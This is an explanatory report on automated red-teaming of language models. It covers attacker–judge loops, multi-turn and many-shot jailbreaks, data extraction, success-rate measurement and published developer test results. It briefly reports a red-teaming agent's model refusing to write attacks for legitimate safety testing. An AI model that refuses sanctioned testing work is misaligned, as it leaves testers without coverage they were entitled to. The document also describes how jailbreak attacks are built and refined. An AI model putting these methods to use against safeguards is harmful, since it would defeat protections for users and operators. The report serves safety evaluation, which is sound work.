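# Automated red-teaming of language models for multi-shot jailbreaks and data extraction

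## What automated red-teaming is and what it looks for

Automated red-teaming is the use of software to attack a language model and record where its safeguards fail. Usually a second language model writes the attacks, while a program sends them, collects the replies and decides what to try next. The name comes from security practice, where a "red team" plays the attacker. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and a business that builds a service on someone else's model can run them on that service.

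The tests look for two kinds of failure. In the first, the model produces something its developer or operator has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak. In the second, the model reveals text it should keep private, such as a stranger's phone number from its training data. Attempts to obtain such text are called data extraction.

### The system under test

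The model is only one part of what a customer talks to. The operator (the business that runs the service) places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's messages. Filters may check the user's messages and the model's replies. Many services also give the model tools to search a database, read a web page or send an email. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a chain from the user interface through the prompt and the model to the output, where each link can have its own defence. It argues that a test must cover all the links and how they affect one another. Services now commonly layer their safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

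The "target" is whatever a test is aimed at, either the model alone or the model with its system prompt, filters and tools. Results for one do not carry over to the other, because a filter may block a reply that the bare model would have given, and a tool may open a new route of attack. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of applications built on language models to the models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore work as a command. Connecting a customer database gives the system more private text that could leak and, if outsiders can write to the database, gives attackers another way in.

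### Why safety training leaves gaps

A language model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection of writing, and then learns to follow instructions. Safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests, uses far less data. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this training. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned both to be helpful and to refuse, so an attacker can word a request such that refusing would break an instruction the model is strongly trained to follow. The second is mismatched generalisation. General training includes unusual languages, encodings and formats that the safety examples don't cover, so the model understands and answers requests in these forms that it would refuse in plain English.

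To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each principle and ran them against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming, which safety training was meant to cover. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack without changing the request, GPT-4 produced forbidden output on none of the prompts, which showed that the attack's success depended on those instructions.

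Those success rates are out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation and tests the hypothesis that a model that resists each technique alone may fail when several are combined. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) attributes jailbreaks to shallow refusal habits. Its evidence is that a model's reasoning can degrade badly while its refusals hardly change, which would be unexpected if the refusals depended on reasoning. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) describes a trade-off, under certain conditions, between closing the gaps and keeping the model useful. These accounts differ on the mechanism, and none has replaced the others.

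A model's refusal of a plain request is weak evidence that it will refuse the same request in another form. A model can also resist attacks on one subject and fail on another. In *EvoFlint*, Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded on none of the chemical and biological behaviours in their test set but on 91% of the cybercrime behaviours.

### The loop of attacker, target and judge

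Since nobody can list in advance the wordings that will slip through, the software searches for them. Most systems use some version of this loop:

1. Choose a behaviour, meaning one specific output that the target should not produce.
2. Have the attacker model write an attack aimed at that behaviour.
3. Send the attack to the target and save the reply.
4. Pass the reply to the judge, which is a model, a classifier or a person, and which decides whether the behaviour occurred.
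5. If it occurred, record the exchange and stop. If not, return the reply and the verdict to the attacker model and go back to step 2, until the query budget (the number of attempts, turns or tokens allowed) runs out.

An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies, while a static test sends a fixed list of prompts. NIST points out that refining an adaptive attack requires no human help and no more access to the target than an ordinary user has.

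Suppose a bookshop's website has an assistant. The system prompt forbids it from revealing the ending of any detective novel, a search tool lets it read the shop's plot notes, and an output filter blocks replies that put a character's name beside a word like "killer". The tester chooses one behaviour to look for, which is revealing the culprit in a novel called *The Lamp at Harrow Point*. The tester also writes down that an attempt succeeds if someone who has never read the book could identify the culprit from the reply.

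Each attempt opens a new conversation. In the first, the attacker model sends a direct question about who did it, the assistant refuses, and the judge records a failure. The attacker model receives the refusal and sends a milder request for a description of the suspects. The assistant describes all five without revealing the ending. The judge records another failure, though a judge that gives graded scores would rate this attempt closer to success. On the third attempt, the attacker model sends a question about which suspects could return in a sequel, and the assistant lists four of them, leaving out the gardener. The filter does not block the reply. The judge applies the written criterion and records a success, and the loop stops after three queries.

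Much of that outcome depends on the set-up. A judge that checked only for an outright accusation would have recorded a third failure. A test without the system prompt would have had nothing to find, because only the shop's instruction made the ending a secret.

The graded score is useful because most attacks on a well-defended target fail, and a plain "no" gives the attacker model little information. Qiao and colleagues have their judge rate the severity of every reply, so an attack that drew partial compliance before a refusal ranks above one that was refused throughout. They end a conversation after three refusals in a row, or at ten turns, to save the budget for more promising attacks.

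*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the founding study of the method, came from DeepMind and tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. An attacker model wrote half a million opening questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. The team then trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", which shows that an attacker model can have a high success rate while trying only a narrow range of questions.

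Perez and colleagues also compared their results with a collection of hand-written attacks. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply in their own test, 37 did not appear in that collection. They still presented the method as a complement to manual testing, since a biased attacker model leaves subjects untried and a faulty classifier misses failures. More recently, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* that automated testing found 47 confirmed failures in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts with the same query budget found 12. This comparison covers only one model, and the team was measuring its own system.

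### Three meanings of "multi-shot"

The bookshop test took three attempts, so it could be called "multi-shot". But people use that term for three different things, and a test plan has to specify which it includes.

- A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages of one conversation. Had the attacker model asked about the suspects and then, in the same chat, about the sequel, it would have been making one. Each message may look innocent, so a filter that reads messages singly can miss the direction of the whole.
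- A many-shot attack is a single long prompt filled with examples of a model complying with requests of the forbidden kind, and the real request comes at the end. "Shot" here has its older technical sense of a worked example placed in the prompt.
- A repeated-attempt attack, also called best-of-N, tries many variants of one request and keeps whichever succeeds. It exploits chance. Most services draw each reply partly at random, so a request that the target nearly always refuses may still get through on the two-hundredth try.

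The three can occur together, such as when a tester runs the same planned conversation several times. They also need different defences. A cap on message length hampers many-shot attacks but not repeated attempts, while a limit on requests per account does the opposite.

### Three places private text can come from

Suppose the bookshop's assistant had quoted the last page of the novel. The words could have come from the model's training data, if the book was in it. Models can store specific training text in their weights, which is called memorisation, and the operator of a service cannot edit that text out. The words could also have come from the system prompt, if the shop had put its plot notes there. Or the search tool could have fetched them into the context, the text available to the model during one conversation. In other services the context holds customer records, uploaded files or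 emails.

NIST separates the extraction of training data from the theft of prompts and context. It also lists theft of the model's weights and design, which this report does not count as data extraction. The distinction between training data, prompts and context matters most when a tester has to confirm a leak. A tester who has the system prompt can compare the reply with it. With context, the text may be genuine, and the tester has to determine whether the user was entitled to see it. Training data is the hardest case because models also generate false but plausible text. When Perez and colleagues searched for personal details, 1,006 replies contained US social security numbers, 825 of them distinct. Only 32 of those numbers occurred in the training data, and 31 of the 32 were apparently dummies such as 123-45-6789, which left one that might have belonged to a real person. Someone without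 access to the training data could not have distinguished that number from the rest.

### Attack success rate

Most tests summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR), a name used for two different fractions. ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, and *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives this as the typical meaning. ASR per behaviour is the share of behaviours on which the attack succeeded. A behaviour often counts as broken if any one attempt worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find that published jailbreak figures count goals achieved rather than attacks, and call the term ASR misleading for that reason.

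Ten behaviours with five attempts each make 50 attempts. Suppose that ten of the 50 succeed:

| How the ten successes fall | ASR per attempt | ASR per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One on each of the ten behaviours | 20% | 100% |
| Four on one behaviour, one on each of six others | 20% | 70% |
| Five on each of two behaviours | 20% | 20% |

All three targets look equally safe in the middle column. However, a persistent attacker can elicit all ten behaviours from the target in the top row, while the target in the bottom row resisted every attempt at eight of them. The per-behaviour figure shows what a persistent attacker could obtain, and the per-attempt figure shows how often a single try works.

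The number of attempts matters as much as the unit. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. That is 67% for five attempts with *p* at 20%, and 98% for 392 attempts with *p* at only 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older method, GCG. The study drew 392 replies per behaviour with its own method and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but allowed GCG only a single reply. The two figures therefore measure different things and cannot show which attack is stronger.

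A single paper can use both senses of ASR. Qiao and colleagues use the share of trials that succeed to steer their search, and the share of behaviours broken for their headline results. The stopping rule also affects the per-attempt rate. If the loop ends at the first success, hard behaviours use more attempts than easy ones, so the rate depends on the rule as well as on the target. Readers can interpret an ASR only if the paper also reports the unit, the attempts allowed per behaviour and the stopping rule.

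### From single questions to planned conversations

The 2022 DeepMind study mostly sent single questions, though it also generated whole dialogues and found that offensive replies grew more frequent as a hostile conversation went on. The same year, the AI company Anthropic released 38,961 manual attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Automated searches over single prompts followed. GCG, from 2023, computes strings of characters that break a model but needs access to its weights. PAIR has an attacker model read each refusal and rewrite its prompt, and TAP extends this to a branching search that drops weak branches. From 2024, Crescendo and later multi-turn attackers moved the search into conversations. One of them, X-Teaming, reported success rates above 96% on the leading models of its time. When Qiao and colleagues reran the older systems in 2026 on 159 behaviours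 from the public test set HarmBench, X-Teaming averaged only 44.0% per behaviour over four newer targets. TAP broke 51.6% of the behaviours on the older GPT-4o but 3.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qiao and colleagues' own system, which breeds and recombines conversation plans, reached 35.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59.7% on GPT-5.4. Its lead over the others is hard to interpret because each rival ran in its published configuration, with no common query budget. The decline of the single-prompt attacks is clearer, and a test made up only of those would now make a target look safer than it is.

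## Planning tests before and after release

Before the first attack, a tester has to decide, in a written plan, which harms and private text to look for, what access the attacker has, which version of the system to attack, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. These choices all affect the success rate, so a tester who makes them after seeing the first results can end up picking the ones that give a preferred result.

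### Which harms and which private text

The list depends on what harm the system could do. The bookshop's assistant needs only a short one: the endings of novels, the shop's system prompt and, if the assistant can look up orders, other customers' addresses. The developer of a general-purpose model needs a far longer list. Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a report that they publish with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, covers tests with plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and further tests on child safety, self-harm, elections and cyberattacks.

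Before software can test a subject heading, someone has to turn it into specific behaviours with a criterion for success. For conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify an invented user's persona, aim and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. For cyberattacks, Anthropic gives each task a goal that a program can check inside an isolated environment, such as whether a set of files ended up encrypted. The program's results leave little room for dispute, but this method only works for harms that leave a trace on a computer.

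A test plan needs separate entries for private text, because harmful requests alone give no evidence about leaks, however many attacks the plan contains. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, sort the goals of their testing tool into 15 categories, with separate ones for leaked credentials, leaked system prompts and personal information. The plan also needs legitimate requests on the same sensitive subjects, because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

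### Access and configuration

Dheekonda and colleagues separate open-box attacks, which use the model's weights, from closed-box attacks, which use only messages and replies. If anyone can download the weights, testers have to plan for both. Outsiders can use only closed-box attacks against a hosted model unless its weights leak.

Closed-box access varies a good deal. A customer who uses a model through its programming interface (API) can write the system prompt, while a visitor to the bookshop's website can't see it. The automated attacker in Anthropic's cyber tests is notified when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. A visitor who gets a vague apology and has to start again is a weaker attacker. If the plan assumes too strong an attacker, the team may spend time repairing failures that few users could cause, but for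 serious harms that is better than assuming too weak an attacker and leaving failures in the system.

The tester then has to say exactly which configuration the attacks will reach, because the configuration can change the results. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with harmful requests through the API with no system prompt, and again on claude.ai, its consumer service, with a near-final version of that service's system prompt. The share of harmful replies was 3.66% on the API and 1.46% on claude.ai. The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the model always reasons before it answers on claude.ai, whereas the API figure combines runs with and without that reasoning. The model also refused more legitimate requests on claude.ai, though still only 0.47%, compared with 0.09% on the API.

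Businesses that build on the API don't get claude.ai's system prompt. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards where minors or malicious users may be present, and they have to test those safeguards themselves.

### How many attempts, and when to stop

Testing with too few attack iterations can make a vulnerable system look secure. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose success rate rose from around 37% at the first iteration to over 85% within three and close to 100% after ten. A tester who stopped after one iteration would have missed most of the failures. The targets were AI agents working with customer records, and the figures don't carry over to chatbots.

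The formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how many tries to plan for. If an attack works once in a hundred tries, a tester needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. With 150 tries, the chance is 78%. Tries in a real search aren't independent, so an adaptive attacker may need fewer, and one that keeps repeating the same idea may need many more.

The plan has to state the unit of the attacker's limit as well as the number. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target, and one conversation can take many calls. Gray Swan, an outside firm that tested the same model's safeguards, allowed its attacker 150 attempts per task. Because one limit counts calls and the other counts attempts, readers can't tell from the numbers alone which firm searched harder.

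When to stop depends on what the tester wants to know. One success is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. To measure how often the attack works, or to get a baseline for comparison after a repair, the tester has to continue after the first success. The test as a whole should end when the budget runs out, because a team that stops when it likes the result will tend to stop too early.

It also helps to write down beforehand which findings would delay a release or require switching off a feature. Anthropic grades a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Under this scheme, a jailbreak that works on one task after days of adjustment is less severe than one that anyone can copy from a forum.

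### Before release and on the live service

A developer testing before release has the weights, the training data and control over every safeguard. It can attack the model alone, then add the system prompt and the filters in turn to see what each layer contributes. Suppose that attacks succeed on 20% of behaviours against the bare model and on 1% with the filters running. The filters are then blocking nearly all the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and a new way past them would make those attacks work again. The developer can also check apparent leaks against the training data, and can use a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without safeguards, as an attacker that won't refuse to write attacks.

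The model a developer tests before release may differ slightly from the one it ships. Anthropic tested Opus 5's cyber safeguards on an earlier snapshot of the model. It is confident that the results represent the final version because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots. That is reasonable for filters that sit outside the model, and checking it by rerunning a sample of the attacks on the released version would take little effort.

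A tester working on the live service tests the whole system, including parts that nobody has described to them. The results are more realistic because users face the same configuration, but they are harder to interpret. When an attack fails, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and so learns little about how close the attack came to succeeding.

The provider may also change the model, its instructions or its filters during a test without announcing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may describe later versions than those tested at launch. A tester can detect such changes by recording the time and stated model version of each attempt, and by running the same small set of attacks at the beginning and the end. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, the target has probably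 changed. The tester can later reuse these attacks as regression tests.

Some services become stricter with users whose activity looks risky. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and one of its safeguards combines warning signs from separate conversations. A tester who sends several hundred attacks from one account may therefore face a stricter system than an ordinary user would, even in a new conversation. The provider may also ban the account. Testers can avoid some of these problems by arranging a test account with the provider, as long as their report states what the provider changed for that account.

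The other constraints are practical ones:

- **Rate limits** cap the number of messages in a given time, so a search that takes an afternoon on the tester's own hardware may take days on a live service.
- **Terms of use** may forbid attempts to get round safeguards. An operator who rents a model should get permission from the provider, and should fill the test system with invented customer records so that a successful leak harms nobody.
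- **Disclosure** means telling the provider about a failure and leaving time for a repair before publishing. Researchers who extracted the text of books from commercial models, for instance, allowed 90 days.

### Scanners, frameworks and agents

Red-teaming tools differ in how much of the search for attacks they automate. The simplest are scanners, which send mostly ready-made attacks and check the replies. Garak, an open-source project from NVIDIA, is a widely used scanner. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, recommends it to a team that has just launched an internal chatbot and wants an initial assessment using hardware it already owns. Garak's attack modules, called probes, cover dozens of categories, including prompt injection, bias and security weaknesses, and modules called detectors analyse the replies. The tester picks the probes and starts the scan from the command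 line.

This kind of scan takes few resources and is easy to repeat, so it is a sensible first step. A clean result shows only that the target withstood those prompts. Public prompts also become less useful over time, since developers can train against them.

Frameworks supply parts that a tester assembles into an attack. PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is a Python toolkit with three main kinds of part: attack strategies, including multi-turn ones such as Crescendo; converters, which change a message's form or medium; and scorers, which evaluate the replies. The tester writes the code that connects them and has to know which parts suit which target. Promptfoo handles most of this through a configuration file, where the tester lists the targets and test cases. Plugins generate the attacks, and the tool grades the replies. Because the file records the whole set-up, a team can rerun the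 same test after each change to its product.

The newest kind of red-teaming tool uses an AI agent to operate the framework. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects the attacks, writes a script, runs it and summarises the results. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent that can draw on more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transforms (ways of rewriting a prompt) and 130 scorers. The agent keeps its scripts, so another tester can inspect and rerun them. Without the scripts, nobody could reconstruct what the agent tried.

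Dheekonda and colleagues argue that operators using PyRIT, garak and promptfoo spend their time on code instead of on the target. Their company offers the alternative, though Dheekonda also knows the older approach well as a co-creator of PyRIT. To support automation, they cite an earlier study that shares two authors with their paper. It covered 214,271 attack attempts on 30 challenges and found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. The people who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

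None of these tools decides what a particular system must not do, which remains the tester's job.

### Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout

Dheekonda and colleagues tested their agent on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. The agent's 68 goals all concerned harmful content or fairness and bias, so the test did not cover data extraction. The agent used three attack methods. TAP runs a branching search over single prompts, Crescendo moves a conversation step by step towards the forbidden request, and Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP) refines prompts in a graph instead of a tree. The agent combined these methods with two kinds of role-play or persona framing, translation, encoding, or no transform. Another model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge.

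The agent ran 674 attacks, about ten per goal, with 7,727 individual trials. This took roughly three hours, or about 43 trials a minute, and the operator wrote no code. On a live service that accepted only ten trials a minute, the same test would have taken about 13 hours.

The headline result is an attack success rate of 85%. The paper doesn't define it, but 85% of 674 is 573, the number of "findings" that the system recorded, and the system also labelled many of those findings as refusals. The severity counts make it possible to work out how many:

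| Outcome | Attacks | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal, but with a judge's score of at least 0.3 out of 1 | 152 | 22.6% |
| Refusal with a lower score | 101 | 15.0% |

The first three rows add up to 573. Splitting the 253 refusals into two rows is an inference, but the arithmetic fits exactly, since 152 is also the number of findings that the system rated as low severity. The 85% therefore seems to include every attack that scored 0.3 or more, even where the target refused. The better figure for how often the attacks produced forbidden output is 59.5%, or 62.5% with partial compliance.

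The rates for individual methods raise a similar problem. Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for Crescendo, 100% for GAP and 96% for TAP. These rates cannot average 85%, so they must be based on a different unit or a different rule for success. They may be percentages of goals rather than of attacks, with several attacks on each goal. The 80% success rate they report for attacks with no transform is more informative. Even if some of those successes were also refusals, the rate suggests that Llama Scout was an easy target for an automated search.

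The agent was fast, but the test covered only a small part of the framework: three of more than 45 attack strategies, four of more than 450 transforms and two broad subject areas. The team expects a comprehensive assessment to take days. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, which includes an interview with Dheekonda, adds that results on a mid-size open model from April 2025 are weak evidence of how current frontier systems would do. The team also did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. The claim that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours is based on the team's own experience of the older workflow.

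In the interview, Dheekonda also said that the model running a red-teaming agent sometimes refuses to write an attack because it judges the operator's goal harmful. Well-aligned frontier models refuse most on subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, where testing matters a great deal. The team chose a Kimi model for this reason, and its evaluations on weapons and child safety were still in progress. Developers can avoid the problem by using their own helpful-only models, but few outside testers have one. Testers should therefore count the attacks that the agent refused to write, because a harm with no successful attacks may be one that the agent never tried.

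Dheekonda confirmed that he hadn't coordinated with Meta before publishing, although the paper includes verbatim harmful outputs. He said the work was meant for awareness and research demonstration, and he hadn't checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks. He defends publication on the grounds that the techniques were already public. That argument is stronger for the techniques than for the outputs, which added little to the evidence and could have been left out.

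The system rated 232 of its findings as critical. Help Net Security points out that somebody still has to decide which of these are real risks in a particular service and which are scoring errors. For an operator, that work may well take longer than the three hours of attacks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tested

The system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) show how two large developers divide their testing. Anthropic has since published a card for newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the Anthropic results below describe only Opus 5. Both companies test their models without production safeguards to see how the models behave on their own.

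| Test | Attack | Production safeguards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single-turn | Plainly harmful requests | Off | 96.34% harmless replies on the API, 98.54% on claude.ai |
| Anthropic, multi-turn, child safety | Simulated users following experts' specifications | Off | 86% of conversations appropriate throughout on the API, 99% on claude.ai |
| Anthropic, cyber misuse | Automated attacker with 400 calls | On | "Very low" attack success rate |
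| OpenAI, static | Fixed jailbreak prompts written by attacker models | Off | Higher refusal rates than earlier models |
| OpenAI, multi-turn | Adaptive attackers, scored by number of attempts | Off | Improvement on earlier models |

The child-safety results show why single-turn tests aren't enough. Opus 5 always replied harmlessly to single harmful requests, but on the API it behaved appropriately throughout in only 86% (±4 percentage points) of longer conversations. Anthropic found that it accepted innocent explanations for requests too readily, though it refused as bad intent became clearer. In other subject areas, failures clustered around requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Overall, its multi-turn results were similar to those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8.

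Anthropic also had outside testers attack its cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Neither 10a Labs, which spent about 16 hours, nor Gray Swan's automated attacker completed any. These tests are better evidence than an internal test alone, although Anthropic contracted the testers and supplied the tasks.

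For its static test, OpenAI collected prompts on biological, violent and cyber subjects that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than one attacker's methods. The multi-turn test also used attackers that were not involved in training. Given *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*, which suits harms that require only one successful attack. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

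### Why these figures don't make a ranking

Astra's 91.5% and Opus 5's 96.34% come from different kinds of tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is safer. Anthropic's figure comes from plainly harmful requests across 16 policy areas, and OpenAI's comes from cyber requests in a set of jailbreaks. A model given the first kind of test would normally score higher, even if it were the weaker of the two.

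Each company also writes its own policies and grading rules. Anthropic grades multi-turn conversations with a different rubric for each risk area, and warns against comparing scores even between those areas. Comparing scores across one company's successive cards is almost as unreliable, because the tests change. OpenAI advises against direct comparison with scores from its earlier cards, and Anthropic attributes changes in its older models' results to updated evaluations.

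Results within a single table are more comparable, but the choice of prompts can still favour one model. OpenAI's static set consists of prompts designed to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it, as the company acknowledges. Astra's results on the set are good evidence that it resists attacks of that kind, but they would overstate its improvement against attacks in general.

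Testers define "critical" differently. Dreadnode's software uses the label when a judge's score reaches 0.9 in certain categories of harm, and it did so 232 times in one afternoon. Anthropic calls a jailbreak critical if it is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective on many tasks, and if the model gives attackers substantial help. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Opus 5.

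System cards also report prompt injection results, which are easy to mistake for jailbreak results. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent working for an innocent user follows them. In OpenAI's internal test of these attacks, Astra withstood 99.79% on average. On a different set of attacks assembled by Gray Swan, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The two tests use different attacks and count attempts differently, and neither measures how often Astra would answer a forbidden request from its own user.

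A fair ranking would need one tester to run the same behaviours on every model, with the same budget, judge and safeguards. An operator choosing between two models can do this on a small scale. The bookshop could put both models behind its system prompt and filter, then send each the same attacks with the same number of attempts. The result would apply only to the bookshop, but the bookshop couldn't get it from either developer's system card.

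## Testing with multi-turn conversations

Anthropic's child-safety tests showed that a model can handle single harmful requests well but still fail in longer conversations. To search for such failures, the tester has to decide how the attacker model plans a conversation, what it does after a refusal, and when it stops.

### Why a request can pass when it is spread over several turns

At turn *t*, the target model M receives the new message *q*ₜ and the list *H*ₜ₋₁ of earlier messages and replies, and it produces the reply *r*ₜ = M(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁). An attacker limited to a single prompt controls only *q*, but an attacker who can hold a conversation can also shape *H*, partly through the replies they elicit from the target.

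Suppose the attacker model opens a chat with the bookshop's assistant and asks who the characters in *The Lamp at Harrow Point* are. It then asks where each of them was on the night of the murder, and which alibis hold up in later chapters. A reader might ask any of these questions, and none of the replies names the killer. But by the fourth message the assistant has cleared four of the five suspects, and the attacker model only has to ask it to finish the list. A filter that checks messages one at a time would find only harmless questions.

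*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two effects. Many safeguards work best when harmful intent is explicit in one message, and early turns may lead the model to accept a premise or produce intermediate material, which makes a refusal at the end less likely. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measure how often attacks succeed, not what changes inside the model during a conversation.

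### Three designs from 2024 and 2025

Zhang and colleagues divide every multi-turn attack into five parts: an overall strategy, a component that writes the next message, a judge that scores the reply, a way to revise failed messages, and a controller that decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. Three older systems implement these parts differently, and researchers still use all three as baselines.

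Given a behaviour to elicit, Crescendo follows one fixed strategy of beginning with something harmless and moving towards the goal in small steps, citing the target's earlier replies to justify each one. It keeps the conversation history, and the attacker model reads each reply before writing the next message. If the target refuses, the attacker rewrites the message and tries that turn again. The attack ends when the judge finds the forbidden output or the allowed turns and retries run out.

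GOAT's attacker model also receives a catalogue of attack techniques. At each turn, up to a set limit, it uses the conversation so far to choose from the catalogue, then writes a message that applies its choice. In *FERRET*, Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) reran GOAT at Meta with a limit of three turns, a helpful-only attacker and added support for images. They gave it broad content policies to violate instead of specific behaviours. Llama Guard, a classifier used as the judge, found violations in 18.1% of conversations with Llama Maverick, 15.2% with GPT-4o and 13.8% with Claude Haiku.

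X-Teaming divides the work among several models. A planner writes a set of different conversation plans for the behaviour, and an attacker carries out one plan at a time. A verifier scores every reply on a five-point scale, and when the scores are poor, another component revises the attacker's message using written criticism. The state therefore includes the plan and the scores as well as the conversation. If a plan fails, the system starts a new conversation with the next one. It stops when a reply gets the top score or the budget runs out.

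To find out which components matter, Zhang and colleagues swapped components from other systems into Crescendo, one at a time. The component that writes the messages made the largest difference, while revision and control had moderate effects. They then combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's revision and control, and the result beat both original systems on 19 of 21 targets. The researchers suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming do well because both write each message after seeing the last reply, whereas the weaker systems in the comparison wrote their messages in advance.

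### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

All three of those systems give instructions to an existing model. Two systems from October 2026, both from teams that include Microsoft researchers, instead train the attacker model, so it learns what to write without a catalogue or a planner. Perez and colleagues also trained their attacker model, but for single questions.

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that takes a behaviour to elicit and writes every message of the conversation at once. A program then sends all the messages in order, whatever the target replies. This shows that an attacker can be effective without reading the replies if it has had enough training.

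In training, the attacker writes a group of scripts for the same behaviour, and each script earns credit according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. The main reward for a script is

*R* = ½ · *a* · (*k* + *d*)

where *a* measures how closely the target's final reply matches the original goal, *k* how far the target complied and *d* how detailed the reply is, each from 0 to 1. The multiplication by *a* discourages wandering. A fully detailed and harmful answer to some other question, with *a* at 0.1, earns only 0.1.

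With this reward alone, an attacker tends to find one strategy that works and repeat it. Song and colleagues added two rewards for variety. One is for strategies that the rest of the group neglects, and the other is for scripts that differ from others in framing, persona and format. Only scripts that already succeed well enough can earn these rewards. When the team removed that condition in a trial with 30 behaviours, the scripts became more varied but the success rate fell from 66.7% to 41.3%.

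The attacker was trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but its scripts also worked on much stronger models. With one script for each of HarmBench's 159 behaviours, the attack succeeded on 13.2% of behaviours against Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With ten scripts per behaviour, these rates rose to 52.8% and 89.9%. A provider could not have noticed the attacker during training, because it trained against a model that anyone can download.

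*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that reads the target model's replies. The attacker is given the behaviour it should elicit and the conversation so far. At every turn after the first, it either stops or writes the next message. It stops when it judges that it has succeeded, or after ten turns. Crescendo and X-Teaming use a separate judge for that decision.

The main difficulty was teaching the attacker when to stop. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it soon either stopped after one message every time or never stopped at all, which Feng and colleagues call decision collapse. Rewards act only on choices the attacker makes, so once it no longer tries one of the two options, rewards can't teach it to use that option again. They addressed this by training the decision separately, showing the attacker the correct choice after each reply.

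The resulting attacker averaged 3.7 turns per conversation on HarmBench. Strongly defended models resisted it when it was trained only on Llama 3.1 8B, so the team trained a new copy against each of four such models. With one conversation per behaviour, these copies elicited 80.5% of the HarmBench behaviours from GPT-oss-120B, 66.0% from Claude Haiku 4.5, 53.5% from GPT-5.4 and 38.4% from GPT-6 Astra, as scored by HarmBench's classifier. With ten conversations per behaviour, the rate reached 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 91.8% on GPT-5.4.

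"One conversation" excludes the attacker's training conversations with the same target. The results therefore apply to an opponent who can practise on the target at length, and a provider that monitors accounts might notice and ban such an opponent. CoFiBreak's results apply to one with no practice on that target. A test plan should specify which kind of opponent it covers.

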